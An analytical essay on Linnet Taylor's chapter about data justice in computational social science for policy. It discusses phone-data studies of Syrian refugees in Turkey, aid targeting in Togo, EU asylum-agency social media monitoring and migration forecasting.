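# Linnet Taylor on data justice and computational social science in policymaking

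## The chapter and the idea of data justice behind it

"Data Justice, Computational Social Science and Policy" is a chapter by the social scientist Linnet Taylor about what happens to people when governments make policy from large datasets that describe them. It is the third of 24 chapters in the *Handbook of Computational Social Science for Policy* (Bertoni, Fontana and colleagues, 2023). Taylor asks who benefits from computational social science, and whether it should have to pass the same checks as other research on human beings.

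Taylor became Professor of International Data Governance at Tilburg University in the Netherlands on 1 October 2021. She leads the Global Data Justice project, which has funding from the European Research Council and aims to develop a framework based on social justice for governing data technologies worldwide.

Computational social science (CSS) is the study of human behaviour by computational analysis of large datasets. The handbook's editors use "behavioural data" in the broadest sense, to include news articles and a town's administrative files as well as survey answers and phone network records. When a mobile phone connects to a nearby mast, the operator logs the connection. Researchers can use the logs of a whole country's phones to estimate how many people travel between two districts, and so where an infection is likely to spread next. Epidemiologists built models of movement for malaria,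 then for dengue and Ebola, and during the Covid-19 pandemic researchers used phone data to follow infections and people's movements in general. The people in the dataset are not asked any questions, and most never learn that a study took place.

### The handbook and its questions

The handbook grew out of a project that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, launched with a workshop in May 2021. Its staff first gathered policy questions that computational social science might help answer, drawing on Commission researchers who work between science and policy. These questions appear in *Harnessing digital trace data and computational methods to address societal challenges* (Alonso Raposo, Baggio et al., 2022), which the handbook's editors cite as *Mapping the Demand Side of Computational Social Science for Policy*. "Demand" refers to what policymakers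 want to know, which the project established before looking for data and techniques. The editors commissioned the chapters with those questions as the starting point, and a table at the front of the book pairs each of the report's 25 headings with a chapter. Most headings name a field of policy, such as tourism or epidemiology, but the third is "Data Justice", which is paired with Taylor's chapter.

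Taylor's questions differ from those of the exercise as a whole. She asks who benefits, and how, when researchers use new data sources for policy. She also asks whether CSS should be exempt from ethics review, and from the scrutiny of power and method that social scientists ordinarily face, because it is new and closely related to statistics. If not, she asks what kind of assessment would suit it. These questions are for the researchers and their clients in government, and they can't be answered from a dataset.

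The two chapters before hers show the contrast. Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu open the handbook by describing how CSS can help a government detect, measure, predict, explain and simulate human behaviour. One of their examples is online hate speech, where computer scientists can build the software that finds it and social scientists can work out what should count as "hate". They say the gains depend on building ethics into the research. Still, they blame CSS's shortcomings during the pandemic on limited data flows, models that different teams built in isolation, and rigid government departments. Stefaan Verhulst's chapter classifies the obstacles to wider use of CSS, including poor access to important data and a shortage of people able to analyse it.

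These three authors consider CSS worth having and see the task as removing what stands in its way. Taylor first asks when an analysis is justified at all, and whether its benefits are in proportion to the downsides of making people visible to officials who could not see them before. She might therefore see a barrier that keeps a phone company's records from a ministry as a protection, where the three authors would see an obstacle.

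### The 2017 framework

In 2017 Taylor defined data justice as fairness in how people are "made visible, represented and treated" because of the digital data they produce. Much of her argument depends on the idea of visibility, by which she means what an institution can see of people through data.

The idea of data justice came out of a disagreement between two academic fields that seldom interacted. In an interview, *Global Data Justice* (Taylor, Richterich and Abend, 2019), Taylor recalls that mobile phones became widespread in lower-income countries around 2005, and that researchers could then study poverty or migration there without visiting. Scholars of development, the field in which she had trained, were enthusiastic because many poor people have no birth certificate, land title or bank account, and phone data offered a way to count them. Scholars of surveillance had spent years documenting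 how databases are used to discipline the people recorded in them, but mostly in rich countries. Taylor thought both were right. She says that counting people in order to serve them is still surveillance, and that surveillance usually ends up being used for control even where that was not its purpose. She described the problem as a tension between a right to be seen and a right to be left alone.

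*Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022) traces Taylor's data justice framework to three earlier proposals. Jeffrey Johnson had written about the power people gain by designing the structure of a database. Richard Heeks and Jaco Renken wanted a theory that would fit local conditions in developing countries. Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz and Jonathan Cable wanted activists to treat surveillance as a matter of social justice as well as privacy. Taylor combined the three proposals into a framework with three pillars, each of which joins a positive freedom (the ability to have or do something) to a negative one (protection from something).

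*Visibility* involves a positive freedom, access to representation through data, and a negative one, informational privacy. A family that appears in no register may miss out on a clinic or a school because planners do not know it exists, so it has an interest in being counted. It also has an interest in not being tracked merely because a company can profit from its everyday data. Taylor argues that people should be visible when this benefits them and is reasonable under the social contract, meaning the terms on which citizens and the state deal with each other.

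For engagement with technology, the positive freedom is a share in the benefits of data, which requires fairer access to devices and services. The negative freedom is autonomy in choosing technology, including the freedom to use none. Taylor's example in the interview is a school or police force that insists on communicating by WhatsApp. Parents cannot choose whether to deal with the school, so doing so should not put their data on a commercial market. She sees similar reasoning in the Indian Supreme Court's September 2018 ruling on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity database. Civil-society groups had complained that companies could demand access to the same records that people needed for welfare. The court held that linking biometric information to SIM cards gravely threatened privacy and liberty, and that a legitimate state aim did not by itself justify disproportionate means.

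*Non-discrimination.* Data Smart Schools' *What is ‘data justice’?* (2019) quotes Taylor's formula for this pillar: "the need to be protected from and to challenge data-driven discrimination". Protection is the negative freedom and the power to challenge is the positive one. Her remarks on proxies, which analysts use in place of facts they cannot observe, show why both matter. Some researchers estimate poverty from how much phone credit people buy, and others guess gender from patterns of phone use. If an agency used such guesses to distribute support, and they were wrong more often for one group than for another, members of that group would need a rule against unequal treatment. They would also need a way to discover and contest the guesses, which is harder because nobody would have told them about the guesses.

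The pillars draw on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges a society by what its members are actually able to do and be, such as being healthy, educated or politically recognised. Sen held that people have to decide through public reasoning which capabilities matter. Taylor bases her research programme on this idea. Her project first studies how people in different regions experience datafication, the conversion of everyday activity into data that others can store and analyse, and then brings those people into debate about how to govern it. The pillars were therefore as much a hypothesis for fieldwork as a finished doctrine, and in the interview Taylor calls them "possible" pillars.

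### Recognition, representation and redistribution

Taylor's vocabulary had changed by the time of the handbook. *Governing data and artificial intelligence for all* (Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues, 2022), a study she co-wrote for the European Parliament, gives data justice three goals: to promote equity, to recognise and represent the interests of different groups, and to create and protect public goods. Two of the three concern groups or the public at large, whereas the 2017 pillars mostly describe what a person may claim. The handbook chapter cites the 2017 article but does not list the pillars. It refers to "social justice concerns of recognition, representation and redistribution" without explaining the terms.

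They come from the American philosopher Nancy Fraser. Taylor does not cite Fraser, but in her next sentence she cites a study by Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Jędrzej Niklas of how European civil-society groups understand data-driven discrimination. *Understanding Digital Inequality* points out that this study is based on Fraser's three-part model.

Fraser's standard of justice is participatory parity, which *Health Inequalities, Intersectionality, and Justice* explains as a genuine opportunity for everyone to act as a peer in public life. Three kinds of injustice block it:

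- Maldistribution is economic. Some classes hold the money and the educational opportunities, and others go without. The remedy is redistribution.
- Misrecognition is cultural. People treat a group as deficient or deviant and deny it equal respect. The remedy is recognition.
- Misrepresentation is political. The rules for making decisions shut people out, or do not count them among those entitled to complain. The remedy is representation.

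A single set of phone records can raise questions of distribution (who profits from the records), recognition (whether officials see a migrant in them as a worker or a suspect) and representation (who chose the research question). *Aadhaar-Led Identification and Datafication Among Informal Workers in South India* applies these three categories to real cases. Drawing on interviews and field observation, it concludes that the Aadhaar identity system has become critical to informal workers' digital participation and is also linked to the inequalities they already suffer.

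Fraser also argued that in periods of upheaval people no longer share even a "grammar" of justice. They disagree about what a claim concerns, who may bring it, and how to settle it. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022), in *Data justice*, think datafication has produced such a period. A complaint about data may concern how it is distributed as a resource or what analysts infer from it. The person complaining may also live far from where the decision was made, under a different government. This is true of much CSS, since researchers in one country often analyse data about people in another.

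Taylor does not say how her pillars relate to Fraser's terms, so any match between them is an interpretation. The share in data's benefits comes close to redistribution, and non-discrimination overlaps with recognition. Representation is harder to match because Taylor used the word in 2017 to mean appearing in the data, while Fraser uses it to mean having a say. A government can count a household in its census without giving it any say. Taylor's pillars do not include a freedom to help decide what data to collect or what to ask of it. She left that to the public debate that was meant to follow her fieldwork. In the handbook chapter, she criticises CSS itself on this point, because the people it studies rarely influence the questions or see the results.

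### The objection about power

Leslie and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London approached this gap differently. They argue that the three pillars may not be "sufficiently nuanced" to capture how power works. They grant that power operates through visibility, but say it operates in other ways too. A technology company that lobbies successfully for weak regulation, for example, exercises power over millions of people without looking at any records about them. Taylor framed engagement as a choice between adopting a system and declining it, which leaves out the possibility that people might help to design the system or write its rules. They also argue that a framework that begins with data technologies will tend to miss injustices, such as colonial rule and racism, that are far older than the technologies and shape how institutions use them.

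Leslie and colleagues propose six pillars of data justice: power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge. Under the first, analysts should work out where power lies, challenge it, and help people build their own. Under equity, developers must ask whether a project should go ahead before they collect any data, since even a flawless system can make an oppressive government more efficient at oppression. Work on access starts from material inequality rather than measurable statistical bias. Leslie and colleagues present the pillars as prompts for reflection, not as a definition. The AI Standards Hub's *Data justice in practice guides* (2023) turn them into practical questions for policymakers, developers and affected communities.

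Leslie and colleagues base part of their case on a survey, which gives it only weak support. They put Taylor's definition to 28 respondents, including some of the project's own partner organisations. Twenty-six agreed or strongly agreed with it and two were undecided. Several then said that it treats people as passive objects of data collection or leaves out colonial history. These are fair criticisms, but they don't amount to rejecting the definition. The argument about lobbying and design is stronger and doesn't need the survey, but it leads to an approach that is harder to apply. An official can check a proposed dataset against Taylor's three pillars in an afternoon, whereas an inquiry into every level at which power operates has no obvious end.

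Taylor's handbook chapter does not mention the critique, but it addresses some of it. She now puts power at the centre, writing that the main question from a justice perspective is what would direct the power that data confers "towards the public interest". She also asks whether an analysis is justified at all, which is very close to what Leslie and colleagues ask under equity.

### The chapter's two conclusions

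Taylor states two conclusions, both in the abstract and at the end. The first is that debate about ethics and justice has not kept pace with the growth of CSS and is long overdue. David Leslie, who led the six-pillar review and also wrote the handbook's fourth chapter, provides some evidence for this. In his survey of the field's standard works, he found that a four-volume collection from 2010 devotes none of its 66 chapters to ethics, and that a textbook from 2014 mentions the subject twice in passing. He also lists guidelines on internet research ethics going back to 2002, so some debate did exist, though largely outside the mainstream of CSS.

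Taylor argues in her second conclusion that CSS has a privileged place in policymaking because of many of the features that make it troubling: very large datasets, collection at a distance, purely quantitative methods, and a focus on policy questions instead of the needs of the people studied. If she is right, an ethics form at the start of a project will not be enough, because policymakers want the features that worry her. She supports her argument with cases, chiefly an analysis of Syrian refugees' phone records in Turkey, but offers no study of how officials choose their evidence.

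## How data about people becomes policy, and who gains

Taylor's argument about power rests on a chain of events. A company collects data in the course of its business. Researchers negotiate for some of it and ask questions that mostly interest governments, firms or funders. Their analysis shows officials where a population lives, moves or works, and an authority then acts on this information. Taylor's chapter covers all of these steps, though it does not number them. The people in the data have little influence at any step.

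### From the company to the researcher

Taylor describes big data as a revolution in the private sector, with policymakers as secondary users of data that companies gathered for other reasons. For example, a phone operator logs a call to bill the customer, so the log records the time and the mast but not why the person was there.

Taylor illustrates how far data can drift from its first purpose with Premise, an app that pays people small sums to photograph or report on their surroundings, such as food prices or construction sites. The company first offered it to development agencies for gathering information remotely, then to businesses studying their markets. Intelligence services later used it to collect data covertly, through tasks such as photographing the locations of Shiite mosques in Kabul. She takes this account from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of June 2021. PetaPixel's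 *Photo App Turns Users Into Unwitting Spies for US Military* (2021), which draws on the same investigation, reports that the app had 600,000 contributors in 43 countries in 2019. Gizmodo reports that it also gathered data from mobile masts and wifi hotspots.

These uses overlapped more than Taylor's account suggests. In April 2019 Premise sued a former employee, and according to the writer Jack Poulson it accused him of interfering with its Gates Foundation contract by telling the foundation about its covert military and intelligence work. A charity and the US military were thus drawing on the same workforce at the same time. IAPP's *Data collection through mobile phone app raising safety concerns* records the reply of Premise's chief executive, who said that contributors gather only publicly accessible data and that the company discloses that it may sell the data. But contributors cannot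 learn from a general notice who wants a particular photograph, and the worshippers at a mosque in Kabul had never signed up at all. In Ukraine, contributors to a project with US Defense Department funding were accused of being Russian agents picking out targets.

Phone records are harder to obtain than photographs of a street. GSMA, the phone industry's trade association, calls them commercially sensitive and tightly regulated in *Mobile Data for Humanitarian Action* (2026). Some operators release a limited dataset to a few research groups. Others keep the records on their own premises and return only answers to queries, or publish a fixed set of statistics. Taylor thinks the need to negotiate access is one reason computational social science is done mainly by high-status researchers at well-funded institutions in rich countries, who also tend to be male and white. She gives no figures for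 this.

Governments have a practical reason to want the results. A national household survey costs over $1 million and takes 12 to 18 months, according to Salah's *Mobile data challenges for human mobility analysis and humanitarian response*, while a mobile operator's records already exist. The danger is that officials will ask what they can learn from the records instead of what the population needs. CrisisReady's *The Use of Human Mobility Data in Public Health Emergencies* (2022) found a wide gap between the complex methodological questions that interest researchers and the simple information that policymakers can use in a crisis. Taylor says the most powerful usually set the questions, but some studies may do more for the researchers' careers than for any ministry.

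### From describing people to optimising them

Taylor argues that AI magnifies these problems because it also lets institutions use data for optimisation, which means steering people or social systems towards a chosen goal. Institutions once used data mainly to see how a population behaved. When they use it for optimisation, any gap in the data directly affects people's opportunities.

Salah recounts an early phone-data competition in Ivory Coast in which one team compared a city's public transport network with the journeys visible in phone records, and proposed four new routes that would cut citywide travel time by 10%. If the residents of a poor district owned fewer phones, a map of these journeys would undercount them. A planner who knew the district could allow for that, but a program that chose routes to minimise recorded travel time would give those residents a worse service without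 anyone having decided to do so.

Still, the difference is one of degree. Taylor names nudging and government by statistics as predecessors of optimisation, and long before machine learning, a badly drawn sample could lead planners to put a bus route on the wrong street. AI lets an institution make many more such decisions with fewer people looking at each. Taylor's main case doesn't reach this stage, since it ends with a map that an official would have to decide to use.

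### The Data for Refugees challenge

The case is the Data for Refugees (D4R) challenge, a research competition that the telecom operator Türk Telekom ran with Boğaziçi University and Turkey's research council. It opened in January 2018 and closed with a workshop in Istanbul a year later. Its stated aim was to improve the lives of the more than three million Syrians who had taken refuge in Turkey.

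Salah, Pentland and colleagues (2018), in *Data for Refugees*, describe what the researchers received. The records covered calls and text messages during 2017 by 992,457 customers, of whom the company had tagged 184,949 as refugees. It applied the tag to anyone with an identity number of the kind Turkey gives to refugees and foreigners, a Syrian passport or a special refugee tariff. The records came in three sets:

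- hourly totals of calls and texts between masts, with the number that involved refugee-tagged lines
- the masts that a random sample of customers used over two weeks, after which the company drew a new sample and issued new random identifiers
- the movements of another sample over the whole year, located only to one of 1,025 districts

Of the second and third data sets, one has more detail in space and the other more detail in time. Earlier research had shown that four points in space and time were enough to pick out a person with 95% accuracy in a database of 1.5 million people, so the organisers never let researchers follow one customer from mast to mast for a year.

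Even so, such records can reveal where people work. Someone's workplace is probably where they make the most calls during working hours, and calls late at night or early in the morning indicate their home. Salah reports that researchers could see from the D4R data how many refugees went to Ordu province for the hazelnut harvest, which cities they came from and how long they stayed.

Taylor examines *New approaches to the study of spatial mobility…*, which Reece, Duvell and colleagues (2019) wrote for the challenge's workshop. Taylor says their model could identify where refugees were working informally. It produced national employment statistics and heatmaps of employment across Turkey. Reece and colleagues wrote that this would allow government and non-governmental organisations to "refine and target appropriate policy", and so create opportunities, economic integration and social mobility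 suited to each area.

Taylor writes that 99% of Syrian refugees in Turkey were working informally at the time. That cannot be literally right, because many refugees were children or had no job. Syrians had been able to get work permits since early 2016, but only if an employer applied, and they could not normally make up more than 10% of a firm's staff. By 2017 about 1.3% of roughly three million registered Syrians had received a permit, so 99% is close to the share without one. An estimated 650,000 Syrians were working informally in 2018, less than a fifth of those in the country. If every permit holder had a formal job, these numbers would put informal work at about 94% of all Syrian employment. Firmer figures came only with the 2018 Turkey Demographic and Health Survey, which was the first to include a representative sample of Syrian refugees, according to the Joint Data Center's *The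 labor market integration of Syrian refugees in Turkey*. The correction does little to weaken Taylor's argument, because a map of where Syrians worked would still have shown almost entirely illegal work.

The map would also have been partial. Türk Telekom had about a quarter of the mobile market, and three-quarters of its refugee-tagged customers were registered as men, although women probably used many of those phones. The tag included some foreigners who were not refugees. An agency that used such a map to place job centres could easily miss women's work, and a labour inspector could go to the wrong factory.

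### Who gained

Taylor concludes that "Data for Refugees" may really have served government, phone companies and academics rather than refugees. She reports no raid, prosecution or deportation that relied on the model. She argues that because Turkish law restricted refugees' work and movement, the authorities had a reason to use anything that helped them enforce those restrictions.

Some of the organisers' own documents support her suspicion of the government. The committee that approved projects and reports included an official from the Interior Ministry's migration directorate, according to a list in Salah's slides (2019, *D4R*). His later review mentions only the education and health ministries. The rules also allowed the committee and a research team to withhold a sensitive report from the public and send it straight to the relevant authorities. Doing so protects refugees from hostile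 neighbours or newspapers, but not from the state.

The state probably did not need the map, though. Hundreds of thousands of Syrians were working informally, many of them in large cities where an inspector could have found them without a model. If the government had wanted to stop them, it probably had enough information to do so. A better example of the danger comes from the United States. In February 2020, as Salah notes in his review, the press reported that the immigration enforcement agency had bought commercial phone data and used it to arrest undocumented migrants. The agency needed no academic study, but the case shows that an authority with a motive will use location data this way.

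For the **phone company**, Taylor expects good publicity and perhaps official approval. Salah's slides list results rejected by the committee, whose chair came from Türk Telekom. They include reports that named the ruling party, for instance in connection with migration and voting, and reports of illegal work in certain areas, such as building sites run by companies aligned with the government. Vinck, Pham and Salah (2019), in *"Do no harm" in the age of Big Data*, write that companies want control over publication partly to protect the people in the data and partly to avoid endangering their own relations with those in power. Taylor doesn't cite this evidence, though it is stronger than her argument from incentives. It also complicates her case, because suppressing a report about a building site would have hidden the refugees working there as well as their employer.

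The researchers gained most clearly. Of the 104 teams that applied, 61 received the data and 31 submitted reports, and an edited book followed. The competition opened the records to many more groups than a private agreement would have. But every team had to have a leader with a permanent post and write its proposal in English, and the scientific committee came largely from institutions such as MIT, Harvard and Oxford.

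Taylor thinks aid groups were unlikely to benefit, because Turkey had laws aimed at organisations that helped refugees. This may be true of local charities, but it is less convincing for the United Nations, whose refugee and children's agencies supported the challenge and carried out their own analyses of phone records. Yet Türk Telekom had approved the description of the dataset in July 2017, and the organisers first contacted the UN refugee agency in September. The agencies could comment on how researchers used the data, but they became involved late in deciding what it would contain.

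Some teams had useful ideas for helping the refugees. Colorado School of Mines' *Researchers tackle big data to help Syrian refugees in Turkey* describes one project, which won an honourable mention, that proposed mobile schooling and health units for seasonal workers. To send a clinic, a ministry would need to know where the workers were, and it could use the same information to send the police. Salah found that such challenges often had limited effects on policy because the projects were exploratory. By 2019 the researchers had their data and publications, but any gain for refugees still depended on what a government chose to do. Taylor's scepticism seems justified here, even without proof that anyone misused the model.

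### What the safeguards covered

As precautions, the organisers named every individual who could use the data, required the teams to destroy it afterwards, and refused applications from defence groups and businesses. Salah and colleagues say the uncertainty of the refugee tag was also a protection, because no one could be sure that a given record belonged to a refugee. They conclude that the database could not be used to track individuals.

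But an inspector looking for illegal workers can start from a neighbourhood without knowing anyone's name. Vinck and colleagues accept that analysts can draw inferences about groups and use them to target those groups. They also say that informed consent is largely absent from the use of call records, and that the challenge addressed its ethical problems "imperfectly". One of the UN refugee agency's conditions was that the data should not let *other* governments track specific refugees, so the condition did not cover Turkey's own government.

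Destroying the data does not remove the method either. Taylor points out that a researcher cannot unpublish a model, and that anyone with the right kind of data can use it. In practice, phone companies and the governments that can obtain their records have such data. This is a narrower group than "anyone", but it includes the party she is worried about. The committee disbanded when the challenge ended and could not screen later papers that used the data.

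### Dual use

Taylor calls the technologies of computational social science dual use, meaning that the same data or method can serve a benign purpose and a harmful one. One example is the movement models that epidemiologists built for malaria and Ebola and researchers reused during Covid-19. Urban crowd monitoring began as a way to manage public events and later helped enforce pandemic rules. It can also show police how a protest develops and who is there, and she says the Hong Kong authorities used it this way "to chilling effect" in 2019 and 2020.

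Salah reviews further examples. One study found unusual days in Rwandan phone records and matched them to earthquakes, but also to protests. Another, which he co-wrote, used regular visits to a basilica in Ivory Coast as a sign that a phone's owner was Christian. The records came from a period of severe civil conflict, when a list of likely Christians could have been dangerous. *Combining Twitter and Mobile Phone Data to Observe Border-Rush* (2024) studied movement towards Turkey's border with Europe when it opened, and cited the refugee challenge as a precedent for protecting privacy when handling phone data.

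Taylor concludes from such cases that people can always claim an innocent history for a surveillance method, and that all such methods are at some point put to uses that actually or potentially violate rights. The second claim is too broad to guide a decision. If it is true of every method, it gives no reason to reject a particular project, because it applies equally to a malaria model and a map of illegal workers.

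Her practical advice is more useful. She wants analysts to follow data and methods from beginning to end and find the points where making people visible damages their rights. This does distinguish the two projects, because the malaria model shows where people travel, and most travel is lawful, whereas the map shows conduct that the state can punish. It also matters who can obtain the result and whether the people it describes can safely object, and refugees in Turkey were vulnerable in both respects.

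### Cash aid in Togo

Novissi, a cash programme that Togo's government set up during the pandemic, is a strong case on the other side, though Taylor does not make the comparison. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the programme in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. Togo had no full register of poor households and could not quickly build one. The researchers surveyed a sample of phone users about their living standards and trained a model to recognise patterns of phone use that went with poverty. The model estimated the poverty of other subscribers, and the programme used these estimates to direct money to the poorest. People applied for and received the payments by phone.

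This was optimisation in Taylor's sense, since a model's output helped determine who got money. Aiken and colleagues measured how often the phone model wrongly left poor people out. These errors were 4 to 21% lower than under the geographic schemes the government had considered, which would have chosen people by where they lived. They were 9 to 35% higher than under methods that rely on a complete social register, which Togo did not have. The government had to act within weeks, and the phone model was the better of its available choices.

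The data and techniques were close to those of the refugee challenge, so the main difference was what the authority could do with the results. In Togo an error usually meant a missed payment rather than an arrest, though a missed payment is serious for a hungry family. Applicants also had a reason to want the state to know about them. The programme still could not reach people without access to a phone, and a rejected applicant would have struggled to contest a score based on calling patterns.

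A later randomised trial compared people who received the transfers with people who did not. Surveys found that the money had improved food security, mental health and people's view of their own economic position. The researchers did not find similar results when they tried to measure these effects from phone data, which had helped the government choose whom to pay.

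## Whether data protection, ethics review and data trusts protect the people in the data

The organisers of the refugee challenge in Turkey hid the identity of every customer, but an inspector could still use a model built from the records to decide where to look. Taylor thinks the problem goes well beyond this competition. She calls data protection law and research ethics "necessary but insufficient", though researchers who comply with them tend to assume that they have protected the people they study. She also discusses data trusts, which put a representative between the people in the data and those who want to use it. She doubts that a representative could help some groups, because they have too little power.

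### Data protection and group privacy

EU data protection law applies to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. An organisation that handles such data must have a legal basis, state its purpose, collect no more than that purpose requires and tell people what it is doing. People can ask to see their data or object to its use. The law does not apply to truly anonymous data, such as a count of phones in a district.

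Group privacy means protecting a group from inferences that can harm it even when nobody can identify a member. Suppose an analyst learns from anonymous totals that people from one region will probably head for a certain border next month. The border police can close the road without knowing any traveller's name. Deleting her own record would not protect a traveller, because the inference comes from everyone's records together. Taylor therefore argues that data that helps someone intervene in people's lives needs a justification, whether or not the law counts it as personal.

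### The asylum office's social media reports

Her main evidence is a letter to the European Asylum Support Office (EASO) from the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU bodies handle personal data. EASO was an EU agency in Malta that helped national asylum authorities. The letter, *Formal consultation on EASO's social media monitoring reports* (Wiewiórowski, 2019), assessed reports that EASO had been producing since 2017. EASO staff searched social media for news of migration routes, smugglers' offers and opinions about European asylum systems. A record published by EASO (2019) lists Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter as the sources.

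Taylor describes the targets as groups assumed to be potential migrants in Africa, but the languages covered a much wider area. The office first listed Arabic, Pashto, Dari, Urdu, Tigrinya, Amharic, Edo and Pidgin English. It later dropped Amharic and added Turkish, Kurdish, Russian, Hausa and French. The reports went to authorities in 28 European countries, to EU bodies including the border agency Frontex and the police agency Europol, and to Interpol and the UN refugee agency.

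EASO argued that the finished reports contained no personal data. Wiewiórowski found email addresses and a phone number in a sample of them. He also noted that staff must have handled personal data, some of it about religion or alleged crimes, to write summaries without it. Many users had posted information to help others travel, while the reports helped governments to control travel. EASO also argued that users could expect to be monitored, given what EU leaders had said publicly about abuse of the asylum system. Wiewiórowski saw no reason to think that people writing in these languages had heard those statements.

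He temporarily banned the monitoring because it had no legal basis. The closest provision let EASO analyse data on a sudden arrival of large numbers of people, but the monitoring was permanent. Collecting information on smuggling and trafficking was outside the office's mandate. EASO's record dates the ban to 30 September 2019, but EDPS's *Social media monitoring reports* (2019) lists the letter under 14 November.

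Taylor believes the supervisor's analysis "overturns a generation of research ethics" built on individual privacy. One passage in the letter supports her. Wiewiórowski warned of group discrimination, in which inferences from social media put a group at risk and its members cannot prevent this by controlling their own data. He thought this could happen even if an agency had obtained the data lawfully. But he took the idea and much of the wording from *Group Privacy*, a 2017 book that Taylor co-edited. The passage shows that a regulator found her theory useful, but it isn't independent support for it.

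Wiewiórowski did not base the ban on group discrimination. On that issue, he told the office to keep revising its languages and keywords and "encouraged" it to add safeguards. He also suggested that a future regulation could make the monitoring lawful by mentioning "publically available sources" and including protections for users. Taylor leaves out both the ground for the ban and this suggestion, so a reader of her chapter could easily conclude that the supervisor had stopped the project because of its effects on groups.

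The case is also a poor example of computational social science. EASO said that its staff looked at groups manually, and its own assessment described analysts translating posts "directly and mentally" into English. They also used a monitoring tool, but the assessment did not explain how it worked. Someone reading posts one at a time can still put a group at risk, so the case illustrates group privacy better than the dangers of large-scale computation.

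### What replaced the monitoring

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/2303* (2021) turned EASO into the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) without adopting the supervisor's wording. The agency bases its analysis of the asylum situation mainly on information from member states, EU bodies and the UN refugee agency, and may consider information from other expert organisations. A separate article lets it use "all relevant sources" for reports on asylum seekers' home countries. One such report, EUAA's *Collecting information* (2026), drew on public sources and interviews with experts.

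The regulation also forbids the agency from passing personal data to international organisations, except to resettle a refugee who consents. The agency must anonymise any personal data in its analysis of the asylum situation. These rules would have kept the phone number out of EASO's report, but they would not have stopped anyone from drawing conclusions about Hausa speakers as a group.

Seven years later, the ban appears to be in place. In September 2026 the EUAA's public register of data processing still listed the social media reports as under a temporary ban. The agency does run a "platform on open-source intelligence", but according to the EUAA's *Data Protection Notice* of November 2024, this is a forum where national experts share methods and tools, not a monitoring system. The stated legal basis for processing the experts' names and email addresses is the agency's general task of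 promoting cooperation between member states. Other laws govern what the experts' own authorities monitor at home.

Events in Greece suggest that this division matters. Chelioudakis (2026) recounts in *Beyond the Border* that Frontex invited bids in September 2019 for a €400,000 project to monitor social media and predict migration, but cancelled it within two months, after journalists and campaigners objected. In February 2022 a researcher found that the Greek coast guard was using EU money to buy similar software as part of a €726,000 contract. The specification called for bots that could imitate human users, map people's friends and followers, and store whole conversations from Telegram groups of up to 10,000 members.

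Chelioudakis runs Homo Digitalis, one of the organisations that complained to the Greek data protection authority. The authority opened an investigation that same month. The supplier delivered the software in March 2023 and received its final payment that November. The investigation was still open in July 2026. Nobody outside the coast guard seems to know whether it has used the software. The Greek system would be far more computational than EASO's and would collect personal data on a large scale, so data protection law plainly applies. The weakness here is enforcement, which Taylor's argument about groups doesn't cover.

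### Forecasts made without personal data

A system that handles no personal data is a better test of Taylor's argument. *Forecasting asylum-related migration flows with machine learning and data at scale* (Carammia, Iacus and Wilkin, 2022) describes one that predicts how many people of each nationality will apply for asylum in each European country over the next four weeks. The authors' listed employers include EASO and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

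For a country of origin, the system first counts events reported in the world's media, such as conflicts and political unrest, and weights 240 types of event by how likely they are to make people leave. It adds the volume of Google searches on 17 topics, including "passport", "refugee" and "Germany". It also uses official counts of irregular border crossings and the share of asylum claims that European countries accept. It looks for sudden changes in each series and estimates how long these tend to precede changes in asylum applications. The system then uses a regression on the past 12 months of data to select the figures that help predict applications. It does this separately for each pair of origin and destination countries, because the figures that predict Syrian applications in Germany may not help predict Venezuelan applications in Spain.

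Carammia and colleagues tested the method by simulating weekly forecasts from April 2017 to September 2019. For Syrians in Germany, the average error was 7%, compared with 15.2% for a standard model that used only past applications. In one four-week period, the system predicted 3,445 applications from Afghans across European countries, and the countries received 3,424. The system was less accurate early in the test, when its training data included the upheaval that followed the EU's March 2016 agreement with Turkey to stop irregular crossings.

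Data protection law hardly applies here, because every input is a total or a news report. Yet when an Iranian searches for information about asylum, she adds very slightly to a signal meant for the governments of countries she may hope to reach. She has no reason to suspect this and can't object to it. Taylor doesn't discuss this system, but she warns that an "early warning system" for irregular migrants could lead to discrimination and narrow the right to claim asylum.

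Whether the forecasts do harm depends partly on how governments use them. EUAA says they are meant to help states process applications quickly and fairly and provide proper reception. A government that expects 3,400 Afghans could rent housing for them, or it could press a country along the route to hold them back. The forecasts give a number for each nationality and destination, so they would be little help in intercepting people on the road. That makes them less dangerous than the map of informal work in Turkey, although both pass the same legal test.

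The EU now uses forecasts of this general kind. EUAA's *Data Analysis and Research* still described the machine-learning system in August 2026. EMN Luxembourg and EMN France's *Forecasting and New Technologies in Migration and Asylum Governance* (2025) summarises a November 2025 workshop on the subject. An EUAA analyst said there that the system combines several statistical and machine-learning models with analysis of events abroad, and that experts from member states then discuss the results and agree on scenarios. Few countries were yet willing to use machine learning in their own national projections. One researcher at the workshop doubted part of the 2022 method, saying that the intentions people reveal through Google searches do not match actual migration.

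In *Supporting Migration Policies with Forecasts*, Bosco, Minora and colleagues (2025) describe a separate model built by the Joint Research Centre. They train a neural network on Frontex's published monthly counts of irregular crossings on five routes, going back to 2009. They then ask migration analysts whether the coming months will be quiet, busy or exceptional, and enter the answer as a number, usually between 0 and 1. The model produces a range for the next 12 months on each route.

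They designed the model for an annual report that EU law now requires. The Commission uses the report to help decide which countries are under migratory pressure, and those countries can receive money from other members or have asylum seekers moved elsewhere. The first report projected a further fall in irregular arrivals in 2026, according to EMN Belgium's *European Commission launches first Annual Migration Management Cycle*. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (Zens, 2026) discusses how agencies might use such forecasts in their planning.

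Taylor would call this optimisation, because the forecasts help the EU to distribute money and people. The forecasts are made for the EU rather than for migrants, though a well-prepared reception centre is plainly in migrants' interest. Alice Fill, a doctoral researcher who spoke at the same workshop, warned that a policy built on anticipating and deterring migration before the border affects fundamental rights and how dangerous the routes are. If she is right, the harm comes from the policy of deterrence, and forecasts contribute by helping governments decide where to apply it.

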